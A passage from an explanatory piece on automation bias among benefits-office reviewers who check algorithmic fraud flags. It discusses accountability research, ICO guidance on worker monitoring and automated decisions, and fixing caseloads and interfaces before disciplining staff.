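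However, accountability had no significant effect on the pilots that Mosier and colleagues tested, and it didn't increase checking in the personnel-selection experiment. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability in two groups, but they described their results in terms of people who felt accountable, and those people may simply be more careful. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that little research exists on accountability when people work with automation.

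The student experiment suggests that it matters what people are accountable for. An office that counts cases per hour makes its reviewers accountable for speed, but it could make them accountable for accuracy by asking them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions with the payslips open. This seems worth trying, but the office should measure the verification rate before and after, since the evidence is too mixed to assume it will work.

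### The reviewer's own data

An audit collects a detailed record of someone's working day. The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers tells employers to explain what they collect, to choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose, and to assess the risks first when monitoring could seriously affect people. For a verification audit, document openings and decision times are usually enough. Keystroke logs, webcams and eye trackers reveal much more, so the auditor should use them only on a small validation sample, if at all. Screen recordings also contain claimants' payslips, which is another reason to delete the recordings once the auditor has classified the cases.

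The office should also tell reviewers how long it keeps the records and who sees individual results. If the auditor gives line managers only team figures, except when there is a specific concern, reviewers have less reason to open documents just to appear to be checking them.

Data protection law may also protect reviewers when employers use their verification rates to make decisions about them. Suppose a dashboard automatically withholds a reviewer's bonus when her rate falls below 80 per cent. In a similar example that the ICO classifies as ADM, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay from his performance data. In another ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts that review as meaningful involvement. A manager who disciplines a reviewer because of a dashboard score, without looking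 at any of her cases, makes the same mistake as a reviewer who relies on an automated output without checking it.

### Changing the work before disciplining people

A low rate across the whole team usually has a cause that the office controls. In the benefits office, the reviewer doesn't have time to check every flag. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. The interface can also matter. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability may erode if a computer system weakens its user's sense of moral responsibility. A screen that offers a score and a button to suspend the payment, but no payslip, could easily weaken that sense.

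The office can test these causes before it blames anyone. Suppose a link from each flag to the three necessary payslips would cut a check from six minutes to two. Checking all 90 flags would then take three hours. The office could give the link to a random half of its reviewers for a month, then compare their verification and catch rates with those of the other half. If both rates are much higher with the link, access was the problem, and warning individuals would have achieved little. If reviewers with the link open more payslips but catch no more errors, the office should check whether they are reading them.

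Disciplining reviewers can also distort their decisions. A reviewer who fears punishment for missing a planted error has a reason to dismiss any flag she is unsure about. According to Data Protection Report's summary of the ICO's 2019 advice, reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. They also need to be confident that an honest mistake after a proper check won't count against them, or they may stop referring difficult cases to colleagues.

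A manager could fairly reply that reviewers respond to consequences as well as to the design of their screens, and the accountability experiment supports this. Some reviewers may approve flags unread even with enough time and easy access, and a claimant who lost her rent money as a result would reasonably expect someone to answer for it. Fixing the work first makes such a reviewer easier to identify and doesn't excuse her. Once her colleagues can check nearly every flag in the time available, workload no longer explains why she doesn't. Her manager should then examine more of her ordinary cases and ask her to explain them before deciding on any penalty.
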